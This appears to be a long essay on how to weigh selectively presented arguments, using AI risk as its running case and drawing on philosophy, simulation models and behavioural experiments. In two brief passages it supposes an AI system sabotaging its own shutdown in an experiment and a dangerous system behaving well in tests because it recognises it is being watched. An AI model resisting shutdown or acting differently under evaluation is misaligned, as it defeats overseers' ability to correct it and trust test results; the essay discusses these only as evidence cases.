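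It is less clear how much she has to set aside. She could set aside only her opinion of this essay, or everything she believes about AI, or every belief she has picked up from science journalism. The more she sets aside, the less she has left to judge her own reliability with. Christensen admits in *Formulating Independence* that existing versions of his principle tend to be vague and that a precise one is hard to write. In *disagreement 1*, an interview with 3:16 AM, he says that disagreement from other philosophers has lowered his confidence in his own view, though he suspects by less than the view requires.

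A believer in AI risk breaks Christensen's rule if he says, "I know the arguments were selected, but I have checked them and they are right, so the selection didn't mislead me." The drugged solver argues for his own immunity in the same way. The sceptic also breaks the rule if she uses her opinion about AI to dismiss the people who might correct it, for example by saying, "Their conclusion is absurd, so they must be bad at reasoning, so I can ignore how many of them agree."

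Higher-order evidence also affects people differently. The solver's dinner companion, who drank no coffee, can still trust the proof about Ferdinand even though she knows the solver was drugged. Similarly, the sceptic's inexperience gives a machine learning researcher no reason to doubt the essay. If that researcher has no connection with the community and finds the technical steps sound, the sceptic has learned something she couldn't have learned from her own reading.

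### When the origin of a belief counts against it

People often discover that they hold a belief because of something unrelated to its truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* gives the example of someone who realises that she would have a different religion if she had grown up elsewhere. That realisation might give her reason to doubt that her belief is rational. The entry refers to work by Elga, Roger White and Katia Vavova on such "irrelevant influences".

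An accidental origin isn't enough by itself to discredit a belief. A modern doctor would not have believed in germs if she had been born in 1500, but she doesn't need to doubt germ theory for that reason, because being born later also gave her much better evidence. We should be less confident in a belief when we have good reason, apart from the belief itself, to think that the process that produced it would have done so even if it were false.

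A timetable clash might send one of two equally able students to a reading group on AI risk and the other to a robotics laboratory. Five years later, the first puts the risk at 30% and the second puts it at 1%. If each has only absorbed the opinions around her, both should move towards the other's estimate. But if the laboratory student has seen experiments that the other hasn't, or the reading group has worked through arguments that nobody at the laboratory knows, the timetable also affected what evidence each of them has, and they should compare that evidence before they compare conclusions.

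Trammell's model of people dropping out of a discussion gives both believers and sceptics reason to worry about their own reactions. Suppose that half the audience is easily persuaded and accepts each step 95% of the time, whether or not it is sound. The other half accepts each step 65% of the time. After five steps, 77% of the first half and 12% of the second half believe the whole case. A believer who knew nothing else about himself should put the chance that he is easily persuaded at 87%.

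The people who left at the first step have the opposite problem. Only 5% of the easily persuaded half rejects that step, compared with 35% of the other half, so about 88% of these early sceptics are hard to persuade. They would often have left even if the step had been sound. We can't infer from either figure whether the case is correct. Each side's reaction partly reflects how easily its members are persuaded, so it should count for less as evidence. An outside record of how often someone accepts good and bad arguments would help both sides more than further introspection.

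### Arguments she knows she hasn't read

The sceptic has read one essay, and she knows there are rebuttals, replies to the rebuttals and technical papers that she will never read. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne has written about the significance of such "unpossessed evidence", meaning evidence that a person knows or suspects exists but doesn't have.

The existence of material she hasn't read shouldn't by itself change her probability. If she has no idea which way that material would move her, the possible increases and decreases balance out, and she should just expect her opinion to be less stable. But she often has some idea. Her friend sent her the essay and not the rebuttal, so most of what she hasn't read about the essay probably counts against it.

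Suppose that the essay, taken at face value, would raise her credence from 2% to 9%. From experience with similar essays, she thinks there is a three in four chance that the best rebuttal would take her back to 2%, and a one in four chance that it would be so weak that she would end at 20%. Her average credence after reading the rebuttal would be 6.5%. She can predict that now, so she should already be at 6.5% rather than 9%.

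A reader of sceptical articles should make the same correction in the other direction. If a critic has talked her down from 2% to 1%, and she thinks a good reply would be equally likely to take her back to 2% or leave her at 1%, she should be at 1.5% before she sees the reply.

The calculation also explains what went wrong when Alexander read Velikovsky. Each book and each rebuttal left him sure, until the next one changed his mind. After the first few reversals he could have predicted another, so he should have stopped being sure of whatever he had read last.

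## When does distrust become immune to correction?

A distrustful reader can reach a point where no evidence could change her mind, even though each step towards it may look reasonable. Alexander had the opposite problem when he read about Velikovsky, because each new book changed his mind.

In a 1972 lecture at Cambridge, the philosopher Saul Kripke described one way distrust can become immune to correction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* gives the version that Gilbert Harman published a year later. Suppose the sceptic knows that AI will not kill a tenth of humanity by 2100. Then any evidence that it will is evidence for something false, so it must be misleading. She ought to disregard misleading evidence, so she can ignore every future argument that it will without reading it.

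This reasoning can't be right, because it would let anyone who knew something dismiss all evidence against it. In the encyclopedia's example, I know that my car is in the car park, and Doug, a reliable colleague, says he saw a car just like it being towed. By this reasoning I could dismiss Doug's report, then a phone call from the towing company, and finally the empty space where I left the car.

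Harman replied that getting new evidence can change what I know. Before Doug speaks, I know where my car is and can infer that any report that it is elsewhere would be misleading. After he speaks, I may no longer know where it is, and then I can't use that knowledge to dismiss his report. If the evidence is too weak to remove my knowledge, I can still dismiss it.

Roy Sorensen developed this reply by calling some of what we know "junk knowledge". I may know that if Doug reports my car missing, his report is misleading, but I should give up that belief as soon as he makes the report. Similarly, suppose the sceptic starts at 2% and knows that a source is right 90% of the time. Before the source speaks, she is 98.2% sure that it either won't say "risk" or will be wrong to say it. Once it says "risk", she should be only 84.5% sure that it is wrong.

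Sharon and Spectre, in *Dogmatism Repuzzled*, think that Harman's reply leaves part of the puzzle unsolved, because it still implies that I can know today that all future evidence against my belief will be misleading, provided I haven't met any yet. They suspect the fault lies in the principle that we know whatever we correctly deduce from what we know.

The sceptic doesn't have to settle that dispute, because she gives the claim a 2% chance and doesn't say she knows it is false. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 49 would take her to even odds. But people often round a small probability down to "that won't happen" and then reason as if they knew it. No likelihood ratio can raise a probability of zero, so rounding down would make her immune to correction.

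### Missing voices and discredited voices

Other people can also bring someone to this state. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, Nguyen distinguishes two kinds of community that writers often confuse. Members of an epistemic bubble don't hear some relevant voices, perhaps because they get their news from like-minded friends. Members of an echo chamber may hear outsiders but have learned in advance to distrust them. To belong, they must share core beliefs that include reasons to trust insiders far more than outsiders.

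Showing people what they have missed can break an epistemic bubble, but it may strengthen an echo chamber. Nguyen imagines a cult leader who teaches that alien ghosts control all outsiders and will make them call the group a cult. When outsiders do so, the members see a successful prediction and trust their leader more. Because people in an echo chamber can hear outside views and still distrust them, research showing that people read news from both political sides is evidence against bubbles but has no bearing on whether echo chambers exist.

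An echo chamber can also persuade its members that independent outsiders all depend on one corrupt source. Each independent warning gives the sceptic more evidence, but if the warnings could all share one fault, additional ones soon add nothing. If she assumes without checking that separate research groups are one community, she ignores most of the evidence they offer.

Such a person needn't be lazy or stupid. Nguyen describes a teenager raised in an echo chamber who eagerly seeks out new sources and checks each one against what she already believes. Because her background beliefs are wrong, the checking makes her trust outsiders less. Nguyen adds that similar beliefs would have served an anti-Nazi well in Germany as the Nazis rose to power, when it made sense to think that most people were untrustworthy. We therefore can't tell from the strength of someone's distrust whether it is a mistake.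 *The Myth of the Good Epistemic Bubble* (2022), however, argues that we should try to escape any bubble or echo chamber we find ourselves in.

Nguyen proposes a drastic way out. The teenager would have to suspend all her beliefs, including those about whom to trust, and start again by giving every source some initial trust. Derek Black, who grew up as a rising star of American white nationalism, did something like this over several years. The change began when a Jewish fellow student invited him to Shabbat dinners and slowly won his trust. Black had already met plenty of contrary evidence, but from people he had learned to discount.

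### Does a warning cancel what it warns about?

A speaker can try to get the same protection with one sentence. A columnist might write, "AI researchers will tell you that their experiments show real danger, but it's all hype." The philosopher Endre Begby calls this evidential preemption. His book chapter *Evidential Preemption* (2021) argues that if it is rational for a hearer to believe such a speaker, it is also rational for her to accept the warning. If she has good reason to trust the columnist's conclusion, she has the same reason to trust his assessment of the evidence, including evidence she hasn't seen. When the researchers later say what he predicted, she has already taken their claim into account.

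Begby's *Evidential Preemption* (2021) says that warning people in advance what others will tell them can be used for a kind of manipulation called "epistemic grooming", but that honest people can use such warnings too. For example, a doctor might tell a new parent what to expect from anti-vaccine websites.

Butzer (2024), in *Against Evidential Preemption*, replies that a warning is also evidence that other people disagree. If you ask a stranger the time and she says, "Others may tell you it's 4 pm, but I say it's 2 pm," you should trust her less than if she had just said 2 pm. On this view, the hearer is right not to change her mind when the disagreement arrives only because she should already have lowered her confidence when she heard the warning. A law professor's expertise outweighs what people say in a bar with or without a warning, and the warning gives you no reason to ignore another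 professor who is just as well qualified.

Begby accepts that one expert's warning about another gives you no reason to distrust the second if the two are equals and a coin toss decided which you met first. But if you have good reason to trust Smith and know nothing about Jones, Begby thinks you learn something new from Smith's warning, namely that Jones is unreliable. Butzer answers that you have also learned that an apparently credible person disagrees with Smith, and that you should allow for this at once, even if the effect is small.

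The sceptic's calculation can include both points. Suppose researchers would report alarming experiments 80% of the time if the claim were true and 20% of the time if it were false. Their reports have a likelihood ratio of 4 and raise her probability for the claim from 2% to 7.5%. If the columnist merely convinces her that the reports are coming, she should go to 7.5% straight away. If he says the researchers would report alarming results 80% of the time even if the claim were false, and she thinks there is an even chance that he is right, the ratio is 1.6 and she should go to 3.2%. The reports would leave her at 2% only if she were certain that he was right. So a warning can weaken later evidence if it describes how her opponents decide what to report, and she needs a reason to believe that description.

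The columnist shouldn't gain much credit when his prediction comes true, either. Anyone who follows the debate could have predicted that researchers would object to a column calling their work hype.

### What happens when people discount those who disagree

Distrust can also harden in a group of honest people who share all their data. O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) built a computer model of this in *Scientific Polarization*, with the long dispute over chronic Lyme disease in mind. In that dispute, two groups of doctors want to help the same patients and can read the same studies, but distrust each other's evidence.

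In the model, between 2 and 20 scientists choose between two treatments. Everyone knows that treatment A works half the time. Treatment B is slightly better, but the scientists know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse. Each starts out with a random level of confidence that B is better. Those above 50% try B on some patients and show everyone the results. The rest use A, and nobody learns anything from this because A's success rate is already known.

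The scientists are less sure of a result when it comes from someone whose opinion is far from their own. If d is the distance between the two opinions, m is how quickly trust falls, and P is how probable the reader thought the result was beforehand, then:

probability that the result is real = 1 − min(1, d × m) × (1 − P)

The reader then averages what she would believe if the result were real and what she would believe if it weren't, weighting the two by this probability. If P is 75% and m is 2, then at a distance of 0.25 she is 87.5% sure the result is real, so she learns something from it. At a distance of 0.5 or more she is 75% sure, as she was before anyone reported it, so her opinion doesn't change.

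With m at zero, every simulated community reached agreement, usually on the better treatment. Across all the settings O'Connor and Weatherall tried, 40% of communities agreed on the truth, 10% agreed on the wrong answer and 50% split permanently. They warn against taking these percentages too seriously, since the results depend on the settings.

Permanent splits appeared only when m was above 1, so that some scientists gave others no weight. When m was exactly 1, everyone eventually agreed, although it took two to three times as long as with full trust. The sceptic therefore has good reason to keep her trust weight above zero, even for a source she thinks is very poor.

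In the model, a small gap between scientists can also grow. One scientist starts at 0.6 and another at 0.3. The first gets a good result with B, and taking it into account moves them to 0.88 and 0.45. The gap is now 0.43 instead of 0.30, so the second scientist will discount the next result more heavily. In another version, scientists who strongly distrust a colleague move away from whatever the colleague's evidence supports. Polarisation is then slightly more common, and the two groups end up above 99% and below 1%.

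Applied to AI, the rule implies that a sceptic at 2% and a believer at 90% would ignore each other completely at any m above about 1.14. But the rule can't explain every stubborn disagreement. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster and the median expert were only about ten percentage points apart, so they would ignore each other only if m were above 10, and O'Connor and Weatherall went no higher than 3 with this rule. Those forecasters still hardly converged, so something other than the distance between their opinions probably kept them apart.

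The model leaves out the situation that worries the sceptic. Nobody in the model lies, selects results or does worse work than anyone else, so distrust can only do harm. O'Connor and Weatherall acknowledge this and give the example of the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which American cigarette companies set up in 1954 and used to spread misleading results. In a related model by Holman and Bruner, one scientist is permanently biased, and the others form better beliefs when they can learn to discount him.

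O'Connor and Weatherall suggest distrusting sources whose evidence persistently differs from most other people's, rather than sources whose conclusions differ from one's own. This is hard to apply to AI risk if most available sources were selected in the same way. The sceptic can at least ask whether she distrusts a source because of how it was selected or because of what it concludes. If she distrusts essays from a small circle of worried people but accepts reassuring ones from an equally small circle, she is judging sources by their conclusions, as the scientists in the model do.

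### Can it be rational to pick holes in only one side?

O'Connor and Weatherall call their scientists' rule reasonable but stop short of calling it rational. Kevin Dorst argues in an essay for Phenomenal World that even fully rational people could polarise because some evidence is ambiguous, meaning it is hard to know how one should respond to it.

Suppose you read two studies, one for your view and one against it, and have time to check only one for mistakes. If you find a serious flaw, you know what to think of that study. If you find none, you have learned less, because the study may be sound or you may have missed a flaw. Dorst argues that you should therefore check the study in which you most expect to find a flaw, which will normally be the one you disagree with. People who do this will tend to become surer of what they already believed.

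If the sceptic fails to find a mistake in her friend's essay, that is ambiguous evidence of this kind. On Dorst's account, it should shift her opinion less than finding a mistake would have, but still a little. Dorst's reasoners therefore differ from the scientists who ignore a distant colleague altogether.

Checking only one side's studies can mislead a sceptic if she forgets that she hasn't checked the other side's. Suppose each side has ten studies, three of them flawed, and she finds all the flawed ones among those that support AI risk. She now has seven sound studies for the risk and ten unchecked studies against it. Unless she has reason to think her own side does better work, she should expect about three of those ten to be flawed too, which would leave about seven sound studies on each side.

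The objection that an argument was filtered is especially easy to raise against only one side. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky calls it a possible "Fully General Counterargument", meaning one that someone can use against any conclusion. Every argument that reaches a reader has been selected somehow, so pointing this out doesn't distinguish bad arguments from good ones. To be useful, the objection has to come with an estimate of how much the selection weakens the argument. Yudkowsky does think a reader should be wary when she first hears an argument and has heard only one side. That is a reason to find the other side, and it no longer applies once she has.

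### A test for immunity

The sceptic can check whether her distrust has become immune to correction by asking what a source could report that would change her mind, and whether she would dismiss that report out of distrust if it came.

The sceptic can explain a report away if she thinks the source would have been just as likely to make it whether or not the claim was true. If she thinks this about everything the source could report, she can learn nothing from that source. This may be the right attitude to one very bad source, as it was for the anti-Nazi reading Nazi newspapers. But she then needs another source that could correct her, and if she can't name one, her distrust is immune to correction.

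A sceptic's responses to warnings and reassurances must also be consistent. If a reassurance from AI researchers would lower her probability of danger, a warning from them has to raise it, even if only slightly. She is therefore inconsistent if she lowers it both times, treating a warning as proof that the researchers are alarmists and a reassurance as proof that even alarmists can't find a danger.

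Someone can pass the test by naming an observation that would come too late to be useful. He might say that he would believe in the risk if an AI system killed a hundred million people. That would certainly change his mind, but he could be wrong for decades before seeing it. He should choose something that would probably happen fairly soon if the claim were true and probably wouldn't if it were false.

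### Sceptics and believers take the test

Suppose a safety group reports that an AI system sabotaged its own shutdown during an experiment. The sceptic replies that the group wanted this result and probably tried many set-ups before getting it. Her objection is fair, and she can say what would answer it. A team with no ties to the group could announce one experiment in advance and promise to publish the result, whatever it was.

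Suppose a team the sceptic doesn't distrust repeats the experiment and gets the same result. If she then says that only people who were already worried would study the question, she has started to distrust the team because of what it found. She could say the same of any team, so no experiment could persuade her. The safest course is for her to write down, before any results are reported, which researchers she would believe.

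Sceptics can also explain away any statement from an AI company, since warnings and reassurances can both help it sell its products. A sceptic can give all such statements no weight without contradicting herself, but then she can't cite the reassuring ones.

AI-risk communities face the same test when they discount their critics. A common reply is that a critic hasn't engaged with the arguments, which is often true, since most people who reject a long case leave before the end of it. The believer should therefore say what would count as engagement, such as summarising the case in a way that its defenders accept. If a critic does that and remains unconvinced, the believer may answer that nobody who really understood the case could reject it. The believer is then using agreement to measure understanding, so no critic could ever qualify.

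Some believers also expect a dangerous AI system to behave well in tests because it might realise it is being watched. They may be right, and if so, good behaviour is weak evidence of safety. If a dangerous system would pass a test 90% of the time and a safe one 95% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds of danger by about 0.95, while a failure doubles them. A believer can reasonably hold this view and still be open to correction if he can describe a better test, perhaps one that examines the system's internal workings or one that the system couldn't recognise as a test. If he thinks a dangerous system would pass those too, he should admit that no test result could reassure him.

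It is hard to say how many people on either side would fail. AI Impacts has published counterarguments to the case for AI risk, and people on LessWrong have discussed Trammell's essay about who stays to hear the arguments. So the worried community is not simply a bubble, but by Nguyen's reasoning it could still be an echo chamber. To find out, we would need to know how much its members trust competent critics. The lack of convergence in the 2022 tournament doesn't settle the matter, because two groups that are open to correction will also fail to converge if each finds the other's arguments weak.

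## How do people respond to selected arguments, on AI and elsewhere?

A sceptic can know how she ought to treat a selected argument and still not treat it that way. Psychologists and economists have studied how people respond to selected information, using court cases, random numbers and investment games. Most of these experiments have nothing to do with AI, but they let researchers compare people's responses with a correct answer, which the debate about AI risk does not.

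### Hearing one side of a court case

Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, gave students short summaries of six legal disputes. In one, a drugstore manager told a visiting union representative, Thornton, to stop talking to employees on the shop floor. Thornton refused, the police arrested him for trespassing, and he later sued the store for false arrest. For each case, students in the main group read the background, either alone or with one side's arguments. Other students, called jurors, read both sides and voted for one. Everyone then guessed how many of 20 jurors had voted for the plaintiff.

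The experiment made it easy to allow for the missing side. The instructions repeatedly said that the jurors had read both sides, and the arguments added no facts to the background. Anyone who read that the store had let Thornton talk to staff for three years could guess that the store would cite its union contract, which allowed the manager's rule.

The students still leaned towards the side they had read. Those who saw only the plaintiff's arguments guessed 12.3 votes on average, and those who saw only the defendant's guessed 9.5. The jurors guessed 11.3. In another experiment, 203 students watched actors deliver speeches of nearly four minutes each, and the gap between the two one-sided groups was 4.9 votes instead of 2.8.

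Hearing only one side also made students slightly more confident. Each student gave a range they thought was 90% likely to contain the true number of votes. In the first experiment, the average range was 10.4 votes wide for students who had read one side and 11.1 for the jurors, although the one-sided guesses were no more accurate and sometimes less accurate. Brenner and colleagues suggest that people's confidence depends mainly on how well their information fits together, and one side's case contains nothing that contradicts it. This may partly explain any confidence our sceptic feels after reading a single essay.

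The bias was largest when both sides had persuasive and evenly matched arguments. When one side was clearly stronger and the jurors were nearly unanimous, it hardly mattered which side a student had read. One-sided material is therefore most likely to bias readers on questions where the omitted side also has strong arguments.

A final experiment reduced the bias by asking one question. All 149 students read one side of each case, and half of them first had to say whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger. This cut the gap between plaintiff's readers and defendant's readers from 7.1 votes to 2.7. The students who answered expected the unseen arguments to be only slightly weaker than the ones they had read, so the bias seems to come from not thinking about the other side rather than from a low opinion of it.

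In these experiments, the researchers assigned the sides at random, and no advocate chose what the students saw. The results therefore show how people handle missing evidence, but not whether they notice that someone has chosen the evidence.

### Numbers kept off the screen

In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) tested how people respond to selected information when they know the selection rule. Participants at the University of Bonn estimated the average of six numbers, each drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them every remaining number on the same side of 100 as their guess. It withheld numbers from the other side, except when it needed some to make up a minimum of three. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before starting, and they could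 earn up to €18 for accurate estimates.

In one task, the six numbers were 150, 110, 150, 110, 90 and 50, with an average of 110. A participant who saw 150 first would normally guess "above", and the computer would then show 110, 150 and 110. The four visible numbers average 130. But the participant could work out that the two hidden numbers were below 100, and numbers below 100 average 70 in this game. The best estimate was therefore:

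(150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110

A control group saw the same four numbers plus two 70s in place of the hidden ones. They had the same information as the main group, but all of it was on the screen. Their estimates averaged 109.8, while the main group's averaged 119.4, about halfway between the right answer and the average of the visible numbers.

Very few people discount selected evidence about half as much as they should, although that would be a natural conclusion to draw. Enke worked out which rule best fitted each person's estimates. About 60% of participants were closest either to the correct rule or to simply averaging what they could see. Just over half of all participants followed one rule consistently. Of those, 87% used exactly one of these two rules, and hardly any made a partial correction.

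If readers of AI arguments divide in the same way, surveys of their average opinion will not show the split. When one reader takes the essay at face value and another allows for how it was selected, their average opinion looks like moderate caution.

Enke then looked for the cause. The participants who got it wrong might have known about the hidden numbers and been unable to correct for them, or the hidden numbers might never have crossed their minds. Three further experiments favoured the second explanation:

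- When the computer chose at random which numbers to hide, there was no selection to correct for. Many participants still averaged the visible numbers and ignored what they knew about the rest.
- When the visible numbers were harder to average, people neglected the hidden ones more, even though each hidden number was always 70 and so no harder to work out.
- When a note on the screen reminded people of the numbers they couldn't see, neglect fell by about half.

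Feedback, by contrast, made no visible difference. Some participants completed six practice tasks and learned the true average after each one, but they neglected the hidden numbers as much as everyone else. More effort might not have helped much either. People who took longer did slightly better, but at that rate, going from full neglect to the right answer would take about four extra minutes per task, and people spent 48 seconds on average.

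The second result is a concern for anyone reading about AI risk. A long technical argument takes up attention, as the awkward numbers did, so readers may be least likely to wonder what is missing when the material is hardest to follow. Our sceptic has an advantage over most of Enke's mistaken participants, because she suspected a filter before she finished the essay. But they knew the reporting rule and she doesn't, so after noticing the filter she has more left to work out than they did.

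### Silence and success stories

In Milgrom's theory of disclosure, a buyer treats a seller's silence as bad news, which forces nearly every seller to speak. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple game of this kind. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence, and senders predicted the receivers' behaviour accurately on average.

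This result shows that people are too trusting, but Cao and Sun caution that it doesn't show they ignore selection completely. The receivers may have marked silent senders down, but not by enough.

The role of feedback is less clear. Jin and colleagues describe the lack of suspicion as a problem that arises without repeated feedback, whereas feedback had no effect in Enke's experiment. Repetition may matter, or it may be easier to learn that a silent sender is hiding something than to learn a rule for estimating averages. Readers of arguments about AI catastrophe get almost no feedback, since they rarely find out what an author left out and can't check whether the prediction came true.

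People also neglect selection when they learn from others' results. Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2024), in *Everyday Econometricians*, found strong evidence of this in an investment game. The problem was worse when the other investors were more sophisticated, because their choices made the projects a newcomer sees less representative. Suppose half of all projects would succeed. If investors choose at random, half of the projects a newcomer sees will succeed. If skilled investors back only the promising ones, perhaps 90% will succeed, and a newcomer who assumes that 90% of all projects succeed will be far too optimistic.

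Arguments may work the same way. If two advocates start with the same material, a reader who ignores selection will be misled more by a skilled one, who shows only the good points, than by a clumsy one, who shows a roughly fair mix of good and bad. Barron and colleagues also found that the bias was milder when the investors' information was more closely correlated.

### Too little discounting, or too much?

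These experiments suggest that people discount too little, but other work suggests that they trust what they see too little. Noor and Yang describe a 2026 working paper, *Confidence in Inference*, in which Hu tests whether people update as if they were completely sure how their information was generated. In the experiment, 95% of participants behaved as though they were not completely sure.

The 95% figure includes anyone who isn't completely confident, even someone with a trust weight of 0.99, so it measures how common doubt is but not how strong. It is also compatible with Enke's results, because a person can doubt the evidence she sees and still forget about the evidence she hasn't seen.

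Yudkowsky's coin example shows how these two habits combine. Three reported heads, taken at face value, favour the heads-biased coin by a likelihood ratio of 8. Suppose a listener never thinks about selection but is so cautious about all evidence that she always uses the square root of the face-value ratio. She will use about 2.8, whatever rule the speaker followed in choosing which flips to report.

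| Speaker's rule | Correct ratio | Correct confidence | Her ratio | Her confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports flips chosen in advance | 8 | 89% | 2.8 | 74% |
| Names three heads at random | 1.42 | 59% | 2.8 | 74% |

General caution can't correct for selective reporting because it discounts every report by the same amount. A reader who relies on it believes neutral speakers too little and advocates too much. In a debate about AI, she would learn too little from a pre-announced experiment and too much from a campaigner's best examples.

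How people respond also depends on how strong the evidence is. Earlier experiments had often found that people react too little to strong evidence. Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals, Underinference from Strong Signals*, tested a wider range of strengths and found that people react too much when the evidence is weak enough. Thaler attributes both mistakes to people perceiving the strength of evidence imprecisely. People with more experience and greater cognitive sophistication overreacted and underreacted less.

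This matters because many selected arguments are weak evidence once we allow for the selection. In the earlier example, one warning from a community with a trust weight of 0.2 had a ratio of 1.22, which may be low enough for people to overreact. A fresh test the sceptic designed herself had a ratio of 9, and she may be more likely to underreact to that. If so, she will treat the two as closer in strength than they are.

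People given weak evidence for a prediction can also think it less likely than people given no evidence, according to research by Steven Sloman, Philip Fernbach and Adam Darlow described by Brown University (2011). For example, hearing about a Senate bill that offered a $250 tax credit for buying a hybrid or electric car can make people expect fewer of these cars, even though the credit is a small reason to expect more.

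The sceptic might do the same after reading a weak article about AI risk. Sometimes that is right, because if people have searched for good arguments for twenty years and their best is still weak, that counts against their claim. But if she found the article by chance and its author wrote it in an afternoon, she can infer little from it about what a better author could have written. In that case, her confidence in the claim should stay the same or rise slightly.

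The question people are answering also affects how they use evidence. Fan, Liang and Peng (2026) gave participants the same information and asked them either to infer the underlying state of affairs or to forecast future outcomes. People reacted too little when inferring and too much when forecasting. *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* attributes most of this gap to the different shortcuts people use for the two tasks. After an impressive AI result, someone might expect too much of next year's systems but learn too little about whether AI systems are dangerous in general. The experiments didn't concern AI, so this is only a guess.

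Finally, some material still influences people who know it is false. Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026), in *Learning From False Stories*, ran online experiments that paid participants for accurate answers. False numbers changed people's beliefs little or not at all, but false stories still had a substantial effect. A distrustful reader may therefore succeed in ignoring a community's statistics while its scenarios still influence her. The effect could favour either side, since a vivid story about a past technological panic that came to nothing could influence her too.

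Journals favour surprising results, so all of these findings were themselves selected. Noor and Yang cite one project that couldn't replicate 64% of 100 psychology studies and another that couldn't replicate 39% of 18 economics experiments. Selection neglect looks more reliable than most single results. Brenner and colleagues found the bias in written cases and in filmed speeches, Enke ran the main experiment a second time with 75 new participants, and Barron and colleagues found neglect in a different kind of game. It is less certain that the weak-evidence findings apply to essays about AI.

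### Forecasters who argued for months

Nobody has run an experiment on arguments about AI in which the right answer is known. The closest are two projects in which people who disagreed about the risk tried to persuade each other. Both are now dated, because their participants were responding to the arguments and AI systems of 2022 and 2023.

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts argued for months but hardly converged. The superforecasters' median was 2.13% and the experts' was 12%. The sceptics and worried participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project didn't change their views much either.

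The Harvard audience's median estimate of extinction risk rose from about 50% to about 70% after a single lecture in March 2026, which multiplies the odds by about 2.3. Their setting differed from the forecasters' in most of the ways that the laboratory work suggests should matter. The audience had chosen to come, heard one main speaker and answered again straight after the talk, whereas the forecasters heard both sides and had months to reconsider. A survey taken right after a lecture may also overstate the lasting change.

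If the forecasters had considered one another equally reliable, their estimates should have converged between the two groups' medians. A simple average of the medians is about 7%, and the geometric mean of their odds, which treats equal proportional changes equally, gives about 5%. The forecasters did not converge on either figure, so each group either thought the other less reliable on this subject or gave too little weight to disagreement among capable people.

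### Why did they move so little?

People who barely change their minds in response to new arguments may be stubborn, and *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) offers some support for this suspicion. In its experiments, people who looked at a grid for longer became more confident in their starting beliefs and gave new signals too little weight. Forecasters who have spent weeks building an estimate may become attached to it in the same way. But someone who has studied a question for weeks may also have better reasons for her estimate, and then she should revise it less than a beginner should.

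The forecasters may instead have discounted the arguments correctly for selection. If a superforecaster did this and gave the worried side's arguments a combined likelihood ratio of 1.2, her forecast would rise from 2.13% to 2.5%. A ratio of 1.5 would raise it to 3.2%. An observer would see almost no movement, even though she had updated correctly. She should also move little if she had heard the main arguments before the tournament, because they had already shaped her first forecast. The same applies to experts who had already heard the standard objections.

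Alternatively, the arguments may have been weak. A poor argument has a ratio near 1 even when nobody selected it, so we can't tell from the final forecasts whether people discounted good arguments or gave poor ones the little weight they deserved. To find out, researchers could give the forecasters evidence of known strength, such as reports about a coin, and see whether they adjust their estimates as much as they should. They could also pick an argument at random from a large collection covering both sides, and tell the forecasters that no advocate had chosen it.

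| Explanation | Response to evidence of known strength | Response to an argument drawn by lot |
|---|---|---|
| Stubbornness | Too small | Still too small |
| Correct discounting | About right | Larger than when an advocate picked it |
| Weak arguments | About right | Still small |

Different priors are often given as a fourth explanation, but they explain the original gap better than they explain the lack of movement. Suppose both groups hear a new argument for the risk and agree that it has a likelihood ratio of 2. The superforecaster goes from 2.13% to 4.2% and the expert from 12% to 21%. Both have learned from the argument, but the gap between them has grown from about 10 percentage points to about 17. If they then hear an equally strong argument against the risk, both return to their original estimates.

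A failure to converge is therefore poor evidence that people didn't listen. Two reasonable people converge when one learns something the other already knew, but they may not if both learn the same new thing. They may even move in opposite directions if they disagree about what a result means. For example, if an AI system passes a safety test, someone who thinks dangerous systems would fail it will be reassured, while someone who thinks only a very capable system could fake a pass might be alarmed.

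The median forecasts are consistent with all of these explanations, and several could be true of the same person. Stubbornness alone seems the least likely explanation, because the superforecasters earned their title by forecasting accurately on other subjects, which is hard to do without changing one's mind. But that record doesn't show that they gave AI arguments the right weight.

### Questions that might settle it

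The participants in the 2023 project also looked for cruxes, or questions whose answers would change their minds. A good crux avoids some of the distrust between the two groups, because both can agree in advance on what counts as a yes. It then no longer matters much whose arguments were selected.

Even a good crux may close little of the gap. Suppose, with invented figures, that a sceptic at 2% and a worried forecaster at 12% pick a question whose answer will be known by 2030. The sceptic thinks a yes is 10% likely, and a yes would raise her estimate to 6%. Since her expected estimate must equal her present one, a no must lower it to about 1.6%. The worried forecaster thinks a yes is 40% likely, and it would raise his estimate to 15%, so a no must lower it to 10%.

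They are 10 percentage points apart today. If the answer is yes, they would be 9 points apart, and if it is no, about 8.4. At least five sixths of the disagreement would remain, even though both would have changed their minds in the right direction and the sceptic's estimate might have tripled. To close the gap, they need a question on which they make very different predictions and whose answer would change both their estimates a lot. Such questions are hard to find if the disagreement is about what happens decades from now, or about how well people will respond to dangers that everyone expects.

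### Wrong about progress, wrong about catastrophe?

The forecasters' record so far concerns AI progress, where questions resolve quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute has found that experts underestimated that progress. This may be evidence that they also underestimated the risk of catastrophe, and that the more sceptical forecasters underestimated it by more, but the strength of that evidence depends on why each person's estimate was low.

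Two forecasters could both put the risk at 1% for different reasons. One gives advanced AI a 10% chance of arriving in time and a 10% chance of causing catastrophe if it does. The other is 90% sure that it will arrive but sees only a 1.1% chance of catastrophe if it does. If rapid progress persuades the first forecaster that the chance of arrival is 60%, his estimate of the risk rises to 6%. The second forecaster's estimate would rise only to 1.1%, even if he became certain that advanced AI was coming. In the tournament, some people with low forecasts doubted that the technology would arrive, while others expected society to handle it.

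We can do a rough version of this calculation for experts using the medians from the institute's 2026 survey, which were 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. We assume that progress will be either slow or rapid, and that one person holds both figures.

| Chance of rapid progress | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 25% | 4% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 75% | 8% |
| 100% | 10% |

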